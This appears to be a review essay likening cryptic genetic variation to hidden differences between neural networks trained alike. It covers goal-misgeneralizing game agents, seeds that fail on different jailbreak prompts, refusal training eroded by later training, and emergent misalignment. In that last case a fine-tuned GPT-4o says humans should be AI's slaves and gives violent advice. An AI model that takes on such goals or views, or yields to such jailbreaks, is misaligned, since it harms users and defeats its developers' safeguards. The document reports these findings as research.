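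*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes this as underspecification, in which many solutions fit the training data equally well. Some of these solutions may solve the problem in different ways and so generalize differently. The paper attributes such differences to the internal algorithms that the networks have learned, and argues that behavioral tests alone can't guarantee that a widely used system is safe.

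Solutions with zero loss aren't all equally likely. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. In this theory, a region of weights has a score of roughly nℓ + λ log n after n training examples, and lower is better. ℓ is the average loss per example at the region's best point, and λ measures the solution's complexity. Simple solutions have a small λ and sit in broad basins, where many nearby weight settings work almost as well.

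Suppose, as an invented example, that a complex solution has a loss 0.001 lower per example than a simple one, but a λ 5 higher. The simple solution has the better score until n reaches about 54,500, after which the complex one does. If the two have equal loss, the simple one scores better however large n gets. The formula describes Bayesian inference, which considers all possible weights at once, and gradient descent may not follow it. If gradient descent has a similar preference, separate runs should tend toward the same simple solutions and so differ less from one another. As with weight decay, though, they could all share the same wrong rule.

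Two networks can even give the same output for every input and still have important internal differences. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a position in the picture and outputs the color there, so the picture shows everything the network does. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a project in which networks evolved without any fixed target image. The researchers rewrote it in a standard layered form, then used gradient descent to train another network to produce the same skull.

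The two networks produced matching pictures in different ways. In the evolved network, parts of the picture that belong together tended to depend on the same neurons. The trained network split them among separate neurons and tangled them with unrelated parts. Varying single weights produced much more meaningful changes to the picture in the evolved network than in the trained one.

The two skull networks are closer to the two P450 enzymes than to the two-weight model. The enzymes did the same work equally well but differed in which further mutations they could accept. The networks give the same output for every input and differ only in how they respond to changes in their weights, so no new input could expose the difference. Kumar and colleagues suggest that such tangling may also hamper learning and creativity in large models, but a network that draws one picture is weak evidence for that.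 The two networks also came from very different procedures, so the example doesn't show that two ordinary training runs would differ this much.

### What would release the difference

Each way of releasing cryptic variation has a rough counterpart in networks. Suppose a developer gives the two-weight model something like a capacitor by adding a rule that sets the output to 0 whenever x1 and x2 have opposite signs.

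| In a population | In neural networks | In the two-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent genetic differences | Different weights, equal training loss | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) |
| New environment | New inputs | On (1, −1), outputs of 0.8 and −0.8 |
| New genetic background | New training | After training on (1, 0), outputs of 1.1 and 1.9 on (1, 1) |
| Capacitor failure | Loss of safety training | Without the rule, outputs on (1, −1) go from 0 and 0 to 0.8 and −0.8 |

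The last row is the loosest match. Safety training is further training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, among other things. Developers add it to suppress behavior they have seen or expect, whereas biologists still dispute whether any capacitor evolved to buffer mutations. Safety training can also fail without revealing any variation. If both two-weight models had ended training at (0.9, 0.1), removing the rule would change the output of both from 0 to 0.8. The rule would have hidden a behavior that both models shared. To show that safety training acts as a capacitor in the biological sense, a researcher would have to remove it from several models and find that they differ more afterward than before.

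Safeguards may also look like general buffers for the same reason Hsp90 did. Developers correct the faults they notice while a model's safeguards are working, so the faults that remain tend to be the ones those safeguards hide. Removing a safeguard could then reveal many faults even if the safeguard had no general tendency to hide them.

### Three things that pass for hidden behavior

When a network does something unexpected, the cause may be a difference between training runs, the model's response to its context, or a change from later training. Only a difference between runs corresponds to cryptic genetic variation. Showing such a difference requires at least two networks that perform alike under the usual conditions but differ on the same new input or after the same new training.

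Context-dependent behavior in a single model corresponds to plasticity in biology, the ability of one genotype to produce different phenotypes. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, give the example of the water flea *Daphnia*, which grows a protective helmet and tail spine when it detects chemicals from predators. Fleas with the same genes grow neither without those chemicals. Similarly, a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, produces different outputs for different prompts while its weights stay fixed.

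Ku and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks that a network could solve using either the examples in its prompt or information stored in its weights. In one task, each image of a handwritten character had a label of 0 or 1, and the prompt included a labeled example of the same character. They varied how often the correct labels changed during training and how often the labels in the prompt were right. After 50,000 training steps, they gave each network prompts that contradicted its current training task and checked whether its output followed the prompt or the weights.

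Networks trained on stable labels tended to rely on their weights, and networks trained on changing labels relied on the prompt if it was trustworthy. When the labels never changed and the prompt was always right, either strategy gave correct answers, but the networks still strongly preferred the prompt. Ku and colleagues suggest this was because storing the labels in the weights was harder to learn. Their conflicting prompts, like the input (1, −1) in the two-weight model, separate strategies that give the same answers on the training data. Such a prompt would reveal a difference between two runs that had settled on different strategies, but a single run that follows its prompt shows only plasticity.

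In some conditions the networks relied first on the prompt and later on their weights. Ku and colleagues compare this with the genetic assimilation of altered wing veins in Waddington's flies. The outcomes are similar, but Waddington selected among flies that already differed genetically. With each transformer, gradient descent kept changing the weights of a single network, so there were no hidden differences for selection to work on.

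New training can also create behavior that was not there before. If a developer trains the two-weight models on (1, −1) with a target of 5, both end at (3, −2) and output 5. Neither was close to doing so before, and the target came from the developer. The biological counterpart is a new mutation. Biologists drew the same distinction between existing and new variation in the dispute over Hsp90 and transposable elements.

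Researchers can test for this more easily in networks than in flies, because they can keep an exact copy of the network from before the training and give it the same inputs. If the copy already shows the behavior on some of them, the training may only have made it more common. If it doesn't, the conclusion is weaker, because an untested input might have produced the behavior. The difference between release and creation can also be a matter of degree. The second model needed 13 steps to learn what the first learned in 4, and it is hard to say how many steps would show that a tendency was new.

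### Earlier comparisons between evolution and learning

Several writers have compared evolution with machine learning, mostly for purposes other than finding a counterpart to cryptic variation. Two examples use learning to explain evolution. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) replaces fitness with a loss function, and its theory is meant to cover the origin of life as well as later evolution. Kounios describes work showing that selection on the interactions between genes is equivalent to a simple kind of associative learning familiar from neural networks.

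Other writers use evolution to predict what AI systems will be like. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, examines the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. That argument is about which systems spread, and it would apply even if the systems had no hidden differences.

The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* comes closer. It says that most directions in both genome space and a network's weight space are effectively neutral, and that changes with no present effect can supply material for later adaptation. Its author has since compared the hidden diversity of evolving populations with the flat directions of a trained network's loss. But nobody appears to have published the more specific comparison, in which networks from separate training runs correspond to individuals with different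 silent alleles, and new inputs or further training reveal the differences. That comparison therefore has no published criticism of its own, and the objections to it come from general debates about evolution and machine learning.

### One network is not a population

Cryptic genetic variation is a property of a population, but developers often train a large model only once. A single run produces one network with no others to differ from, so in the strict sense it has no cryptic variation.

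Networks from separate training runs can have hidden differences, and even a single run could have turned out differently. A developer who got the weights (0.9, 0.1) could have got (0.1, 0.9) from another random seed, and the two networks would respond differently to the next round of fine-tuning. When conditions change, a population of ten trillion ribozymes can adapt through the few that are already suited to the new conditions, but a developer with one network has no others to select from and must use whatever that run produced. Training twenty networks and keeping the one that does best on a new task restores both variation and selection, though only among twenty candidates.

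A single network can also hold the kind of potential that Rajon and Masel found in single genomes, where the effects of different sequences offset one another. The two weights offset each other in the same way, because only their sum affects the training loss. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each isolate one weight and reveal an effect that was hidden in the sum.

It is also unclear what counts as the genotype. In Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, the evolving population consists of the algorithms that researchers publish, and training is development, the process that turns a description into a working organism. On that account, two networks trained from the same code with different seeds are like identical twins who grew up slightly differently, and their differences are not genetic.

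Developers copy and fine-tune trained weights, so a difference between two networks passes to every model built from them. Twins don't pass on what they learned in this way. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes the related point that what animals learn is lost when their generation dies. He uses it to argue that the evolution of human abilities is a poor guide to how AI abilities will grow. Unlike an animal's learning, trained weights and any hidden differences in them can outlast the model that first had them.

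### Gradients are not random mutations

Mutations arise whether or not they help, while gradient descent computes which way to move each weight. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) shows that trying many random changes to the weights and keeping the best one can still approximate stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of the training data. As the number of tries grows without limit and the steps become very small, the chosen change approaches the step that SGD would take.

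The limit is far from practice. In a model with more than about 100 weights, a random change almost never comes within 30 degrees of the gradient's direction. But SGD's steps also vary widely in direction, and with batches of four images the angle between two of them was most often about 80 degrees. Many different directions therefore lead downhill. Kucharavy and colleagues tried only 20 random changes per step, and after 800 steps their network of 9,854 weights recognized more than 60 percent of handwritten digits. That is far better than chance but poor for the task.

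Their proof assumes that the gradient is not zero, so it does not cover networks that have reached zero loss, where the hidden differences in the two-weight model lie. Gradient descent stops at zero loss, while a population with random mutations keeps drifting. Many mutations of a ribozyme have little or no effect on its activity, but when Kucharavy and colleagues applied random changes to a fully trained network, all of them made it worse. The network could still have zero-loss directions. In the two-weight model, a change in a random direction almost never points exactly along the line of solutions, so it almost always raises the loss a little.

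So the objection is about how hidden differences arise, not whether they exist. In the two-weight model they come from the starting weights, and gradient descent preserves them because it never moves along the line. Gradient descent also makes these differences matter less for later learning. A ribozyme that needs four mutations at once may get no advantage from the first, and chance alone has to supply the rest. Gradient descent gives every weight a direction from the start, so the disadvantaged model still learns, but more slowly. Large networks can still get stuck in ways that the two-weight model can't represent.

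Robustness may also be less useful to networks than to proteins. Researchers call a solution flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and Kucharavy and colleagues liken flatness to a population's tolerance of neutral mutations. They trained networks to recognize eight of the ten digits and then showed them the other two. The flatter networks handled corrupted images better, but their only advantage in learning the new digits came from recognizing the old ones better. The study compared only three training setups, which differed in several ways at once, so it only weakly suggests that the P450 result may not carry over to networks.

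### No steady growth

In biology, hidden variation builds up over time, so an older population that has avoided bottlenecks should tend to hold more of it, up to the point where new mutations balance losses.

Hidden differences don't have to build up in the same way during training. In the two-weight model, the hidden difference stays at exactly 0.8 however long training lasts, because every training example pushes the two weights equally. With weight decay, longer training reduces it. In the experiments by Ku and colleagues, networks changed strategy partway through training, some from the prompt to the weights and others the opposite way, so hidden features can change with time without growing. A model's training time therefore doesn't indicate how much is hidden in it. But a difference present from the start can still matter as much as one that took ten thousand generations to build up.

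### Developers as breeders

Some writers think selective breeding is a better comparison for training than natural selection, because developers choose a model's data and rewards, while no one chose the environments in which wild animals evolved. Dogs became suited to life with people because people decided which dogs would breed, and developers can likewise reward the behavior they want. On this view, gradient descent has an advantage over breeding because it adjusts every weight instead of waiting for a useful variant to be born.

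A developer can remove particular hidden differences by changing the training data. If the training set for the two-weight model includes the input (1, −1) with a target of 1, only the weights (1, 0) have zero loss, and every successful run ends there. Similarly, in Iwasaki and colleagues' simulated gene networks, individuals that experienced more environments in their lifetimes stored less hidden variation. But to add that example, the developer has to know that x1 and x2 always occurred together. With thousands of features, nobody can include every combination, and the remaining hidden differences will involve combinations that nobody thought of.

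Breeding also doesn't prevent cryptic variation. Waddington was acting as a breeder when he assimilated the altered wing veins, and much of the evidence for hidden variation in maize comes from crosses that geneticists chose. A breeder selects on traits that show up under farm conditions, which leaves alone any variation that has no effect there. If training is like breeding, developers do the selecting and have more power to expose hidden differences, provided they know where to look. But training, like selection, still acts only on differences that affect the result.

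## Do networks trained alike diverge when their inputs change?

Machine-learning researchers first documented hidden differences between similarly trained networks in work from 2019 to 2022, on models that are now old by the field's standards. Later studies still use that work's terms and methods.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data that the developer keeps back for testing. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable, but the models may behave differently in use. The 2022 journal version draws its examples from image recognition, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and the prediction of clinical risk from health records.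 Some failures in use have simpler causes, such as badly chosen data. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* says that behavior can vary between training runs even after developers deal with those causes.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies shared the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

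On ordinary held-out examples, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The copies also tended to make the same mistakes. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1 percent of examples, whereas two models that each erred independently 16 percent of the time would agree on about 72 percent.

The researchers then used a test designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often gives the right answer, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples like that one, the copies scored from 0 to 66.2 percent, and guessing would score 50 percent.

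The copies diverged in only one of the test's six main categories and were reasonably consistent in the other five. Even in that category, the best copy did far worse on the swapped sentences than on the ordinary test, so all the copies seem to have relied on the shortcut, though to very different degrees.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and coworkers, who found that the copies that handled these sentences fairly well lie in a different low-loss region of weight space from the copies that failed. In the two-weight model, by contrast, a single line of solutions connected the good model to the bad one.

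### Capable agents with the wrong goal

A network that acts could fail more seriously than one that gives a wrong answer about a sentence, if it used its skills to pursue something its developer did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed networks doing this in simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by giving it a numerical reward.

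In one game, the agent had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right end, usually passing the coin by. In another game, an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner wherever the cheese was.

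The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but gets little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare how probable the agent's behavior would be if it were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if it weren't. Each probability is an average over the possible goals or goalless mechanisms, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand.

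As an invented example, suppose an agent makes ten moves in a row toward the top right corner. If an agent heading there makes the right move 90 percent of the time, the ten moves have a probability of about 0.35. A program that picks among four directions at random would make them about once in a million tries. Even if the corner had only a one in a thousand chance of being the goal before we saw the moves, it would now be more than 300 times as probable that the agent was heading there as that it was moving at random. If the agent also fails to get the cheese, it meets the definition.

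*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports similar behavior outside reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of sums with two unknown numbers. In each example, the model first asked the user for the unknowns. When the researchers gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before answering. This shows that a large model can misgeneralize, but because they used a single model, they couldn't tell whether one from another training run would have done the same.

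### Shared bias and individual difference

Shah and colleagues say that when several solutions are equally good, the one a training run reaches depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as the starting weights. An inductive bias is a tendency of a network design and training method to favor some solutions over others. It pushes every run the same way, while random effects make runs differ.

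We can separate bias from variance by training several networks from different seeds. If t is the intended result on a test, the runs' average squared distance from t equals the squared distance between t and their mean result (the bias term) plus the variance among them. Suppose the test measures the share of levels in which an agent gets the coin, so that t is 1. If all ten runs get it in 10 percent of levels, the bias term is 0.81 and the variance is zero. If five runs always get the coin and five never do, the bias term and the variance are both 0.25.

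Only the variance among networks trained alike corresponds to cryptic genetic variation. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents' wrong goals were consistent across several random seeds, so most of what they found is bias that the agents share.

Individual differences and shared biases also call for different remedies. A developer who trains ten networks and keeps the best can get rid of a bad individual difference, but not a bias that all ten share. Changing the training data can reduce a shared bias. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often.

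### A thousand maze agents

Agents that shared one of these errors turned out to differ individually. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, which looked like a general preference for color over shape. To study this result, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them on over 10 million episodes.

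The researchers first had to make the experiment faster and fairer. The original program shrank each picture before giving it to the agent, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects in pure colors and used small mazes without dead ends, which cut a training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to 40 minutes. Their first agent still went for the yellow gem.

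Then they trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes, and tested each in the same 1,000 new mazes. They defined an agent's preference as the share of mazes in which it reached one object before the other. Because an agent crosses an irrelevant object by accident about 20 percent of the time, they counted 80 percent as a full preference. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random.

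With the red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several skilled ones had no preference. With a green line, many preferred the line while others still preferred the gem. The seeds therefore made little difference when the line was red and a large one when it was green, much as Terry and colleagues' shrimp diet exposed hidden variation in tadpoles only at certain levels of crowding.

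The explanation is that the agent receives a picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is full red plus full green. An agent could find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel and do equally well in training. The table shows what each kind of agent would detect against a black background.

| Choice | Agent using the red channel | Agent using the green channel |
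| --- | --- | --- |
| Red line or yellow gem | Detects both | Detects only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects both |
| Red line or green line | Detects only the red line | Detects only the green line |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds to test this. The agents split roughly evenly between the red and green lines, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, since they can't detect red well. They tended to, but the first preference accounted for only 56 percent of the variation in the second, so shape or something else must matter in some runs. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which the color channels alone can't explain.

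The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels and so allows more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and found some habits in only one agent. For example, only one skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

If a habit occurs about once in 500 runs, someone who trains ten agents has a 98 percent chance of not producing it. The rate is uncertain because the researchers looked for oddities across 22 measurements per agent, and with that many measurements some agent is likely to stand out on one of them. But each comparison used 1,000 mazes, so the odd agents did behave differently and weren't just lucky or unlucky in the test.

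This is the clearest match to cryptic variation among networks so far. The agents did the training task equally well but differed when given new objects, and the researchers could partly identify why. However, the agents differed in how they recognize a target that they reach in about four steps. The experiment doesn't show that runs can differ in long-term goals, which would have to guide an agent through many different situations.

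### Which prompts a model fails on

Language models could differ in a similar way in what they refuse to do. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared models on adversarial prompts, which are written to get past a model's refusals. They started from existing models with a billion weights each, trained on 25 data recipes, or ways of choosing and filtering the training text. Each recipe had three runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and each run used a different seed.

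Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts and recorded the share that were not refusals. They then calculated the correlation between these shares across the prompts for each pair of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' shares rose and fell together perfectly.

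Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each share, which lowers the correlation even between identical models. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities, measured by how well the results from one half of a model's answers agree with those from the other half. If the raw correlation were 0.72 and both reliabilities were 0.9, the corrected correlation would be 0.8.

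Two models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984 in which prompts they failed on. Models from the same data recipe but different seeds had 0.811, and models from different recipes had 0.779. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The drop in correlation from a new pretraining run was therefore about five times the further drop from a new recipe.

Even so, 0.779 is a high correlation. The models had the same design and safety training, and some prompts are harder than others for all of them, so much of what determines the failures is shared. As with the BERT copies, the individual differences are in addition to this large shared component.

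The data recipe mattered more for how often a model failed. It accounted for 49 percent of the variation in the models' average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the order of the safety training for 19 percent. These shares are rough, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 70 percent for the recipe.

The pattern of failures was distinctive enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. For all 75 runs, the researchers could match the second safety-trained model to the first by finding the most similar pattern. The differences between runs therefore persist when the safety training is repeated.

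The measurement relies on a program to identify refusals, and the program misses many of them. It put the average failure rate at 53 percent, but an audit lowered the estimate to 28 percent. To check whether the program's errors had created the gap between runs, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. The gap remained, though it was smaller with their labels (0.156) than with the program's (0.203).

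The match to cryptic variation is looser here than in the mazes. The safety training included adversarial prompts, so the models had already been trained on this kind of input, although the researchers removed test prompts that overlapped with the training. Average failure rates also differed somewhat between runs, so the models differed in more than which prompts they failed on. Finally, a refusal is a response to one request, so two models that refuse different requests need not have different aims.

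### The same seed twice

In the two-weight model, the starting weights fully determine which solution training reaches. Chang and colleagues tested whether the same holds for language models by pretraining one of their models two more times from the same seed, with exactly the same starting weights and data order.

The reruns could still differ because of rounding. A computer stores numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. If it keeps three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding 1.00 then gives 1.01. The processors that train networks don't always add numbers in the same order, and these differences can grow over a long training run.

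Models from reruns with the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844 with the original run's models and with one another. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models from different seeds and 0.985 between models that shared a single pretraining run. Repeating the seed therefore made the models only slightly more alike than using a new one.

The seed controls the starting weights and the data order, and sharing just one of them made no measurable difference. The correlation was 0.822 for models whose pretraining runs shared only the starting weights, 0.822 for those that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for those that shared neither. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found something similar in ordinary performance. The loss of small language models varied almost as much between runs when only the starting weights or only the data order changed as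 when both did.

In these models, most of the hidden difference seems to arise during training, not from the starting point. This is closer to a population that collects neutral mutations than to the two-weight model, where the difference was present from the start. The reruns all copy one original run, so they can't show how general this is. Still, they suggest that a developer who wants to preserve a particular model's hidden dispositions has to keep its weights, because retraining with the same recipe and seed may not reproduce those dispositions.

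### Do larger models grow more alike?

If larger models agree more from one run to the next, hidden differences in small ones might be a poor guide to the systems people use. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found some evidence that larger models do agree more. They compared five runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At many points during training, they measured how much the runs differed in their predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word).

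Their measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over possible tokens of p·log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that two models give to the same token. It is zero if the models agree exactly. If only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them 90 and 10 percent while the other gives them 60 and 40, the divergence is about 0.23.

At the start, every model gave all tokens roughly equal probability, so the runs were similar. They became more alike as they learned how common each token is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged sharply, as they began to use the preceding text. After that, all but the smallest models slowly became more alike again, and the larger models did so faster. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun.

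The loss fell steadily through all four phases, even while the runs were diverging. A falling loss is therefore not evidence that separate runs are approaching the same solution.

The later convergence was also uneven. Runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on grammatical words such as "the", and much less on nouns, verbs and rare tokens. On rare tokens they ended further apart than they had started. We would expect hidden differences to last there, because training seldom tests predictions of rare tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues also used test text from the same collection as the training data. BERT's copies were consistent on that kind of text too, so the reconvergence doesn't show that larger models would agree on unfamiliar inputs.

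Other studies have also found much in common between runs. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained the models that Fehlauer and colleagues used, adding 45 runs to five existing ones. They found that training was highly consistent across seeds, with a few outlier runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped the internal organization of four small models from different seeds and found the same large-scale structure in each. However, it examined only one of the four closely and did not investigate the source of the smaller differences.

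The evidence on how a network's size affects variation between training runs is mixed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The larger version's error rate had a standard deviation of 2.24 percentage points between runs, compared with 0.80 for the smaller one. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that scores on several standard tests varied greatly across eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even when all the runs used the same data in the same order.

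In a more recent study, three separately trained copies of a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests (*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, 2026). Averages can hide differences on single tests, and on a test of grammar the three copies were 1.6 points apart. Three copies are also too few to reveal rare outliers like those among the maze agents, and cryptic differences by definition don't show in ordinary test scores.

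Researchers haven't tested larger models the way Chang and colleagues tested theirs mainly because training them takes so much computing time. Chang and colleagues cite work by Madaan and coworkers, who pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights that differed only in their starting weights. Each run took about 15,000 hours on one high-end processor, or 150,000 hours for all ten. Gopher had 40 times as many weights as each of these models. It is unknown how much separately trained models of Gopher's size would differ on unfamiliar inputs.

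### Branches of one training run

Models that share nearly all their training can also have hidden differences. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a language model with a billion weights partway through pretraining, after 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens, about 1 percent of its earlier training. One copy trained on ordinary web pages, and another on safety text that described harmful situations and criticized unsafe answers to them. All six then had the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

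After this training, the branches were within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. The researchers then applied preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. This training aimed at helpfulness rather than safety, and as a side effect all the branches refused fewer harmful requests. The web branch's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety branch's by 24.0. This 8.2-point difference was large compared with the variation between seeds (standard deviation 0.9).

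The same thing happened when Lu and colleagues replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on arithmetic. Both branches learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's by 6.1. Further training revealed the difference between the branches, as further mutation did for Bloom and colleagues' two P450 enzymes. In the mazes, new objects were enough to reveal a difference between the networks.

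These branches differ in their training text, though, as well as by chance. When the researchers trained two branches on the same two batches of text in opposite orders, the branch trained on the safety text last kept far more of its refusals. The developer could therefore choose the hidden difference, which makes it unlike a silent mutation. The protection was crude, because that branch also refused more harmless requests.

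The effect weakened as the last batch became a smaller part of the whole. When the researchers added the 500 million tokens after 49 billion, the safety branch's advantage was 9.1 points, counted slightly differently from the figure above. It was 3.0 points after 504 billion tokens and only about 0.5 after 4 trillion, close to the full length of that model's pretraining. Lu and colleagues did not test a batch that grew in proportion. One percent of 4 trillion tokens would be 40 billion, 80 times what they used.

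## Does fine-tuning release dispositions already present, or create new ones?

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against human values or its developer's intentions, for example by giving dangerous advice. The fine-tuning may have released a disposition the model already had or taught it a new one. Biologists faced much the same question in the dispute over Hsp90.

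### From insecure code to bad advice

Jan Betley and coworkers reported the effect in 2025 and published a journal version in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0 percent for the original. Its philosophical reflections included the view that humans should be slaves to AI, and on other questions it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice.

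Nature Asia reports that the effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The 20 percent figure applies to selected questions, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would get such answers.

Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and bad advice on car maintenance. They usually measure it with a second language model, the judge, which scores each answer from 0 to 100. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, call an answer misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence condition excludes nonsense that a damaged model might write. Their judge agreed with a human on 88 to 96 percent of answers, depending on the kind of request.

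Training examples don't have to be bad to cause broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, made two datasets from chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site. One paired each question with its most upvoted answer, and the other with its most downvoted. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more.

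### Three explanations

Fine-tuning may bring out a character the model learned in pretraining. To predict human writing, a model must imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious ones, and later training makes a helpful assistant its usual character. A model that learns to plant security flaws may become more likely to write like someone who would plant them on purpose, and who would also give bad advice. Zhang and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025) and Marks and colleagues (2026) for explanations of this kind. They also cite Orgad and colleagues (2026), who describe fine-tuning as releasing harmful capabilities already in the weights.

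Another possibility is that fine-tuning wears away the safety training that had covered up earlier behavior. New training often overwrites what a network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2023, Qi and coworkers found that fine-tuning on harmful examples could misalign a model and that even harmless examples weakened its alignment somewhat. On this account, the insecure code matters less than continued training without any safety examples.

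Soligo and coworkers (2026) found that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misalignment in a single subject. If every training example gives reckless financial advice, the rules "be reckless" and "be reckless about money" fit the data equally well. The model may then learn something new from the examples and apply it widely.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the whole story.

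| Observation | Character from pretraining | Worn-away safety training | General rule easier to learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on narrow but harmless data | Little misalignment | Some misalignment | Little misalignment |
| Questions with the worst answers | Those that suit the harmful character | Those the pretrained model answered badly | Those most like the training examples |
| Less harmful text in pretraining | Less misalignment | Less misalignment | Little change |

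### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models with 32 billion weights on various narrow datasets. They collected 50 or 100 answers to each test question and had a judge score how harmless the answers were. They then calculated the correlation, across questions, between each fine-tuned model's scores and those of the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse requests.

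The average correlation was about 0.3 on each of three question sets, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for roughly 9 percent of the variation. On 24 questions from the Betley group's work, none of the 16 correlations was significant. That means little, because a correlation across so few questions must exceed about 0.5 to meet Zhang and colleagues' significance threshold. Across their 1,414 ordinary user questions, a correlation of 0.07 would be significant, but two of the five fine-tuned models fell short of that. In those two, the pretrained model's behavior had almost no bearing on where the misalignment appeared. The other three must have had correlations well above the average.

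Even a clear correlation could come from the questions, because some leave more room for harm than others, whichever model answers them. Askin and colleagues had a judge label prompts, without seeing any answers, by how easily they allow a coherent but harmful answer. Fine-tuned models gave more misaligned answers to the prompts with higher labels. Two unrelated models could therefore have correlated scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing their fine-tuned models with a pretrained model from another family, which would show how much of the 0.3 correlation is due to the questions alone.

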